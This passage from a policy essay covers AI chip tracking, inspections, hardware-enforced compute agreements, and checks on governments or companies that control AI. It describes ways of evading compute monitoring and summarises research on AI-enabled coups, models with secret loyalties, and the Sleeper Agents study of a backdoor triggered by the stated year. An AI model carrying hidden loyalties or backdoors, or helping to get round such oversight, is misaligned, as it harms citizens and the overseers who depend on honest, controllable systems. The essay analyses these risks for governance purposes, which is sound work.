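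Nvidia itself has since started to require some tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software reads data from a customer's chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software, so that US officials could audit where the chips were. Before that, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

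Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the about 5.9 million that Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia specified no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

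### Inspectors and electricity meters

Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the registry and check them for tampering. They can also question staff and look at records. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to such inspections, but they take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. Video tours are cheaper, but Avellar warns that a company could stage one or use AI to fake the footage.

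The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would have to organise such visits for export controls, had a small budget and outdated technology in July 2026. Private auditors could do some of the work if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the tracking bill in Congress calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones. A company that knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive.

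Electricity use can help inspectors decide where to go. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can use 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. An electricity company would notice that, and infrared images can reveal the heat. But other large computers, such as those that forecast the weather, also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often monitors would mistake other work for AI training.

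### What are the chips doing?

Cloud providers can often recognise AI training without inspecting the customer's program, by measuring how much power the chips draw, how heavily they are used and how much data passes between them. In one set of tests, such a method was right 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work, which is the case that matters most for enforcing an agreement.

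Training logs could provide stronger evidence. A developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. A verifier could then repeat one stretch of the training from a saved copy and check whether the result matches the next one. The verifier would need the weights and the data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. One proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust, but nobody has yet shown how to make the whole procedure both secure and efficient.

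Chips can also produce signed records of their own work without revealing the program. The H100 has a protected area for this, called a *trusted execution environment*, which Nvidia designed to keep cloud customers' data private. But it doesn't protect the chip from physical attack by its owner. The H100 also counts its own operations, but the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might be able to alter the readings.

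### Ten thousand chips in a third country

If a company near Kuala Lumpur buys 10,000 H100s, a registry can establish that the chips exist, who bought them and where they should be. It can also be used to put an upper limit on how much computation they could do. If the chips do useful work at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

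The registry can't show whether the chips are still there, so inspectors could pick entries at random and ask to see those chips. If 400 of the 10,000 were missing, checking 75 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 40 were missing, the inspectors would have to check more than 700 for the same chance. A location check would shorten the search by showing which chips hadn't responded, though some of those might be broken or switched off.

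Even if all 10,000 chips were in place, a Chinese company could be renting more of them than the November rule allows without a licence. The registry wouldn't reveal this, because the chips wouldn't have moved or changed owner. Officials would need the Malaysian company's customer records to identify the renter, and evidence about the workload to determine whether the renter was training a model or running one.

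Monitoring can depend heavily on the chip seller's own count, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. C4ADS, a research organisation, has linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and the United States and Singapore are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied all of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips and "counted every one". Outsiders cannot verify this, and Nvidia profits from the sales. An independent registry with random inspections would let someone other than Nvidia check the count.

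### Hardware that enforces an agreement

Some researchers want AI chips to prove that their users are following the rules, and to stop working if they aren't. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each chip in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the chip would pass through this processor. It could then sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train" without revealing the model or the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys used to sign these statements and could also destroy the chip.

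The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. The owner might set its own rules, or a group of states might set them together. With invented numbers, an agreement that required several states to approve a large training run might work like this:

1. Five states agree that any run above 10²⁶ operations needs the consent of three of them. Each state keeps a secret key for signing, and every device holds the five matching public keys, which can check signatures but not produce them.
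2. A laboratory asks for permission and states which devices it will use and how many operations it needs. Each state that agrees signs the request.
3. The guarantee processors look for three valid signatures. If they find them, the chips can work together until the run reaches its limit or the permission expires. Otherwise the processors allow only smaller runs.
4. During the run, the processors tell one another how much work they have done, so that the laboratory can't split a large run into several small ones.

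Nobody has built such a system. Ansari lists questions that its designers would have to answer, including who chooses the states, how they protect their keys and what happens if one of them doesn't reply. The hardware would enforce the voting rule even if the rule were unfair. For example, if silence counts as refusal, a state can block a rival's project by doing nothing. If three of the five states are close allies, they can approve their own runs and refuse everyone else's.

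Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processors might require a software update about every three months and disable the chip if they don't receive it. This would let states correct faults and change the rules as AI develops. It would also let whoever issues the updates shut down every device by withholding one. But the same technology could protect a dependent country. A developer could put its model on devices there and give the country permanent, private access, while the hardware stopped anyone there from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The country could then keep using a model like Mythos 5 even if another government ordered its developer to switch it off.

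The engineering is also unfinished. The enclosure would have to resist governments with laboratories for taking chips apart, and nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. Ansari thinks perfect protection is unnecessary because even a powerful state would find it uneconomic to open thousands of chips one by one. It may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later, much as IAEA safeguards aim to detect diversion of nuclear material. A back door added during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because every chip would have it.

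Time is another problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip monitoring, and that it would take another 4 years to spread widely. If they started at the end of 2026, it would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The proposal depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, but by then China may be making many more of its own. Chinese companies could use chips without the device unless China had joined the agreement.

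### How can a buyer check the supplier?

Countries that buy chips also need to know whether the supplier, or its government, can see what the chips are doing or switch them off. China raised this concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had a back door.

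But it was right about the lawmakers. Earlier that year Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's answer to the Chinese accusation: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company's security chief, David Reber, argued that a hidden switch would help hackers, and contrasted it with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it isn't a kill switch, but it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds.

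The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, left out Foster's idea of stopping chips from starting up. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

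Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the draft offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips had been diverted. Audits, location checks or regular statements from a trusted company could qualify. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry under American control.

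CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says it forbids kill switches. The June wording is narrower. It does not direct the department to require kill switches or *geofencing*, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, but it leaves the department's other powers unchanged. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have little reason to treat the present wording as a permanent promise.

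The June draft also exempts chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Foreign companies would have to account for their chips, but foreign governments would learn nothing about how American companies used their own. During the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States answered a similar complaint by opening its civilian nuclear plants to inspectors.

American technology companies worry that monitoring will drive customers away. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, their trade association ITI objected to a version of the act that mentioned checking workloads. It wrote that allies already doubted the privacy and reliability of American technology, though it called those doubts unfounded. ITI's members want to sell abroad with few conditions, but the objection is reasonable, because a government may let the United States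 know where its chips are but not what they are used for.

Buyers can check some of this themselves, because the part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on a customer's servers is open source and engineers can read it to see what it sends. The code doesn't show what the chip's own circuits do. James Petrie has designed a small off-switch that would take about 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the switch would use one two-millionth of them, and a buyer without the full design would have very little chance of finding it.

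Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor and letting all the countries involved monitor its manufacture. Experts from each country could then take apart a random sample of the processors and compare them with the design. However, the design of the AI chip beside each processor would still be secret, and Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to reveal it.

A buyer that doesn't trust its chips can disconnect its data centre from outside networks so that no shutdown command can reach the chips. But the chips then can't respond to location checks either, so the supplier would have to send inspectors.

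## What can check the controller itself?

A government can take apart some of its imported chips to look for a hidden off-switch, but it can't make the United States sell it more. Other countries or the controller's own citizens need a *counterweight* to limit how the controller uses its control. Some counterweights, such as treaties, need the controller's consent, while others, such as rival supply, don't. For each one, we can ask what abuse it would stop, who could remove it, and why the controller would tolerate it.

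### What China and the allies can withhold

The United States relaxed technology controls three times in 2025 while negotiating with China over rare earths. In July it lifted its ban on selling chip-design software to China. It also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip that month, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of a trade deal covering magnets. In November it suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they held at least a 50% stake.

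The software ban and the subsidiary rule are better evidence than the H20 decision that Chinese pressure worked, because the United States gave them up in an explicit exchange. The H20 decision had another likely cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had been lobbying President Trump to allow the sales. The United States kept its ban on the most advanced chips throughout. Rare earths therefore gave China some protection against new restrictions, but didn't get it the chips it most lacked.

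Such pressure can also escalate, as it did over the subsidiary rule. China announced its controls on foreign-made goods ten days after the United States issued the rule, and Trump made his tariff threat the next day. Each step was much larger than the last, and the Chinese rules would have affected factories in countries outside the dispute.

Either side can also weaken this counterweight by building its own supply. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were not on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, partly because China feels less urgency as it works towards making its own technology. If China comes to need fewer American chips and the United States fewer Chinese magnets, each will have less to lose from a dispute.

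The allies that make chips and chipmaking machines also have leverage over the United States, but there is little evidence that they have used it. In late February 2026 the US Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have required even close allies to invest more in American data centres to buy large quantities of AI chips. It withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). Allied governments may have objected, but so may chip companies or other American officials. The allies' place in the supply chain had not stopped officials from considering the rule.

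American AI companies also depend on foreign customers for a growing share of their revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this gives the companies a reason not to cut those customers off, but that the June 2026 order overrode their commercial interests. A country such as Kenya, which hosts data centres but makes no essential part of a chip, has almost nothing to withhold.

### Why dependent countries find it hard to bargain together

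According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI, but as a group they can keep some control over the technology they use. By October 2026, 20 countries and the European Union had signed a joint statement calling for measures to control the most advanced models. Norway and Finland led it, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as just a call to action, though it may be a sign that these countries are starting to coordinate.

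The European Union has larger plans to share hardware. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and help build four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI processors. Even five would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In 2026 the UAE paid for a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Gulf partnerships could help European countries buy compute from more providers, as AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) suggests, but the Gulf's advanced chips need American licences. All these arrangements can protect a country if an American cloud company closes its account, but they give much less protection from the US government.

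Buying chips together wouldn't give these countries much power over Nvidia either. An order for 500,000 chips would be about a twelfth of the chips the company was expected to make in 2026, and Nvidia could easily sell them to someone else while chips are scarce.

Bargaining together over the terms of access could achieve more, but each member has a reason to make its own deal first. Suppose, with invented figures, that five countries could each get concessions worth 10 from the controller if they held together, but only 4 if they negotiated separately. Instead of conceding 50 to the whole group, the controller could offer 12 to the first country that left. If the group then collapsed and the other four settled for 4 each, the controller would concede only 28. Each member can foresee this, so each is tempted to leave before the others do.

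The UAE has reason to keep both options open. It signed the joint statement, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group set up in 2025 to secure the supplies needed for AI. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and Britain also attended the ceremony. The declaration warns against hostile actors gaining "undue economic leverage over the participants", but the United States leads the group and has the most leverage over the other participants.

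Membership of the group didn't bring equal terms. The UAE, which had negotiated separately, got easier terms than Singapore under the American chip rule issued the same month.

A coalition is harder to break up if no single member can veto its response. Since December 2023 the European Union has had a law that lets it retaliate when another country uses economic pressure to force a policy change on the Union or one of its members. A large enough majority of governments can approve the response, so the controller can't block it by making a deal with just one government. But the governments in that majority still have to be willing to risk their own supply to defend another member.

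### Can a promise of access bind the United States?

After the June order, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended that governments negotiate assurances like those they already seek for energy and defence supplies. The United States would publish the grounds on which it could restrict access, consult its allies beforehand, exempt them where possible, and offer a remedy if it broke these commitments. Customers would also ask for contracts that give them notice and time to switch. A month's notice would help a programmer a great deal, but it would not help a hospital that needs six months to test a replacement.

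A contract with an AI company is not enough, because the company has to obey its government, and other countries don't always believe a government's promises. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

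A treaty would be a stronger promise, but Congress can override it by passing a later law, which American courts will then follow (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). Some treaties also have no effect in court unless Congress passes legislation to carry them out. The wartime promises to share atomic technology with Britain were weaker than a treaty because they were only agreements between leaders.

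Even if a country wins its case, it may get money when it needs access. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux Nation, but it seized them less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were owed about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. Similarly, an arbitrator might award compensation to a country that lost access to an AI model during a cyberattack, but only years after it needed the model.

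Any access agreement would probably need an exception for national security, and the hard part is settling who decides when it applies. In 2022 a World Trade Organization panel rejected the American claim that a security exception covered its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the organisation had no authority to review the claim. If the United States could decide for itself what counts as a security threat, an access agreement wouldn't have stopped the June order.

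### Access in return for safety

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a broader bargain in *Chips for Peace* (July 2024). The United States and its democratic allies would use their control of chips to get countries to make three commitments. Members would regulate their own AI developers to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, partly through export controls. Membership would be open to most states that accepted the terms.

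Members would agree on common safety standards but write and enforce their own laws. To check compliance, an international body would send inspectors, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models.

The shared benefits could include cheap access to models, reserved computing power, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country must not be able to collect chips and model weights and then leave with them. The coalition could prevent this by letting the country use models in data centres elsewhere, but then it could also cut off a country that had done nothing wrong.

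Expulsion is a serious threat to a country that buys chips, but not to the United States, because the other members would need American chips and software as much as before. O'Keefe expects members to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he doesn't say how these would work. He also expects governments to be lenient with their own leading companies, and even more reluctant to regulate state-developed AI.

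No government has adopted the whole package. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) develops a similar idea, a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that hadn't passed an international body's safety checks. The United States does attach conditions to chip access, but it has mostly asked for investment, protection against diversion and distance from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips to make deals with countries that might otherwise side with China. The countries that signed the joint statement want controls on advanced models but don't have the chips to enforce them.

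### Could minority members stop a majority holder?

William MacAskill proposes giving other countries votes over the technology itself. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he describes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its approval.

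Votes would depend on ownership, and the United States would own 52 per cent, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits this condition.

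The omission matters because companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If votes are counted only among countries, the American share depends on who buys the last 23 per cent of the project:

| | Ownership | Votes if countries buy the last 23% | Votes if companies buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries that follow the rules | 10% | 10% | 13% |
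| Later buyers | 23% | 23% | 0% |

In the last case, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. This is probably a drafting error, because MacAskill says elsewhere in the proposal that the United States should have 52 per cent. Capping the American vote or restoring the second condition could fix it.

A determined majority holder might also ignore the votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them.

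Dividing the weights would protect stored copies, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run. If American officials took over a data centre while the model was running, the other founders would have to shut it down quickly. MacAskill doesn't say whether one country could order a shutdown alone. If it could, any founder could stop the project for selfish reasons. If all nine had to agree, the United States could prevent a shutdown.

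Bostrom describes a compromise in which several countries hold secret keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres. With six countries and a rule that the machines need at least three messages to keep working, any four countries could stop them by staying silent. But the United States would control the buildings and might replace the parts that check for messages. Ansari estimates that hardware designed to resist such tampering is years away, so for now a minority could delay a takeover or make it harder, but probably couldn't prevent one.

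The minority members' best chance to get real protection is before the project starts. The United States would want foreign researchers, first claim on new chips and help with the cost, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold lithography machines. MacAskill thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, because the proposal leaves the United States in control of nearly everything. That control would make the proposal easier for the United States to accept but give the other members less protection.

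Bostrom favours spreading ownership through the stock market. In his *open global investment* model, private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This is close to how things work now, since anyone with access to the American stock market can already buy shares in Google's parent company or Nvidia. A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the country.

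Owning shares may bring little influence. Bostrom allows for classes of shares with different voting power, such as 1 vote for an ordinary share and 1,000 for a founder's share. If a company had 1 million ordinary shares and 2,000 founders' shares, the founders would have two-thirds of the votes but be entitled to only 0.2 per cent of the profits.

The model protects investors' money fairly well. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue in American courts. Bostrom thinks this protection is stronger than a treaty, although the government can still freeze foreigners' assets in an emergency. But a foreign government that owned shares in Anthropic would have had no vote on the June order, and its hospitals would still have lost access to the AI models. Shares give a country part of the profits from AI, which partly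 compensates for its dependence but doesn't guarantee access.

### When a government or company turns on its own public

Foreign shareholders and allied governments could do little if a government used its AI against its own citizens. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, because it would no longer need many people to cooperate. They warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, that developers could build secret loyalties into systems others come to rely on, and that a few people could keep the strongest AI abilities in hacking, planning or weapons design for themselves. Whoever controlled a large share of a country's compute could run more copies of such systems than anyone else.

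South Korea shows how much a leader usually depends on soldiers' cooperation. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and within three hours 190 legislators had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Robots or drones that obeyed only the president might have kept the legislators out.

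A legislature can forbid such systems and refuse to pay for them, but only if it knows about them, so a government can weaken this check by keeping its AI programme secret. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew about the project to build the atomic bomb. Even Harry Truman, the vice-president, was not told of it until after President Roosevelt died.

Courts can stop an illegal order, but they are often slow. The June order lasted only 18 days, and a coup could be over sooner. Courts also need officials to carry out their rulings. Courts are more useful for setting limits in advance, such as a ruling that agencies need a warrant before using AI to search citizens' messages.

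An AI company could refuse to help its government, but the government can make refusal difficult, for example by using the Defense Production Act to make companies put its orders first. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told American security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to build a secret loyalty into every model the agencies use. But if the government itself is the danger, its operational control keeps the companies from intervening.

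Company boards can also struggle to check a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Whether or not the board was right, its legal power to remove him was not enough without the support of employees and investors.

Outside auditors could test models for secret loyalties and check who is using large amounts of compute, and for what. But hidden behaviour is hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with deliberate flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An auditor who didn't know what would trigger it could easily miss it, so auditors need access to training data and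 records as well as the finished model. They also need to report to someone neither the company's leaders nor the president can dismiss.

Governments and companies have some reason to accept these checks because each fears the other. A president doesn't want to rely on weapons that a company secretly controls, and a company doesn't want the government to seize its models. But they have much less reason to check each other if they are working together, and then citizens have to rely on the legislature, the courts and insiders willing to speak out.

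### Would sharing control make AI more dangerous?

Supporters of concentrated control argue that the controller may need to act quickly, either to slow down a dangerous technology or to keep it from an aggressor. A developer whose AI starts to behave dangerously may need months to make it safe. It can stop to do that work if its closest rival is a year behind, but if the rival is only a month behind, stopping may let someone less careful take the lead. MacAskill thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, which is one of his main reasons for wanting a single project.

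More developers also mean more chances for someone to be reckless. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 5 per cent with one developer and about 40 per cent with ten. The 5 per cent is invented, but the risk grows with the number of developers whatever figure we choose.

An agreement to slow down AI would also be harder to verify if compute were spread out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, and move them into monitored facilities. Every new national data centre would give inspectors more to monitor. CNAS (2025) recommends offering partner countries useful AI applications to reduce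 their desire for advanced compute of their own.

Shared control can also make it harder to deny technology to an aggressor, because one member may refuse to act or fail to enforce the rules. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls through a committee, COCOM. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg nevertheless supplied the Soviet Union with machines and control systems for making quieter submarine propellers. If the United States had to win a vote before cutting off a country about to invade its neighbour, people could die because of the delay.

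These are strong arguments against giving every country its own advanced AI project, but weaker ones against giving more people a say over a single project. MacAskill's proposal would reduce the number of developers while increasing the number of governments that have to approve the most important decisions. But he worries that a joint project might be slow, leak secrets or concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private companies.

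Concentrated control also helps only if the controller uses it well. A government with a year's lead could spend the time on safety, but also on weapons or on making its position permanent. A single controller might have only a 5 per cent chance of doing something disastrous, but nobody else might be able to stop it if it did. The controls may also gain little time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and that smuggling is only part of the reason.

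Exclusion can also create new developers, as it did with the Galileo satellites and Ariane rockets. Bostrom hopes that countries with a stake in an American AI company would feel less need to race against it. He admits that this wouldn't currently make America's rivals give up their own projects, but thinks it might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

Different decisions could also have different rules. The controller could stop a dangerous model or suspend shipments at once, but the restriction would end after, say, 30 days unless a court or a council of allies renewed it. The June order would have fitted within that limit. Clayton and colleagues similarly advise dominant powers to reserve coercion for clear and limited purposes. The rule would have to prevent the controller from declaring a new emergency every month, and allow restrictions on an aggressor to be renewed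 while it was still at war. It would do little good if AI advanced so quickly that the controller could gain a permanent advantage within the first 30 days.
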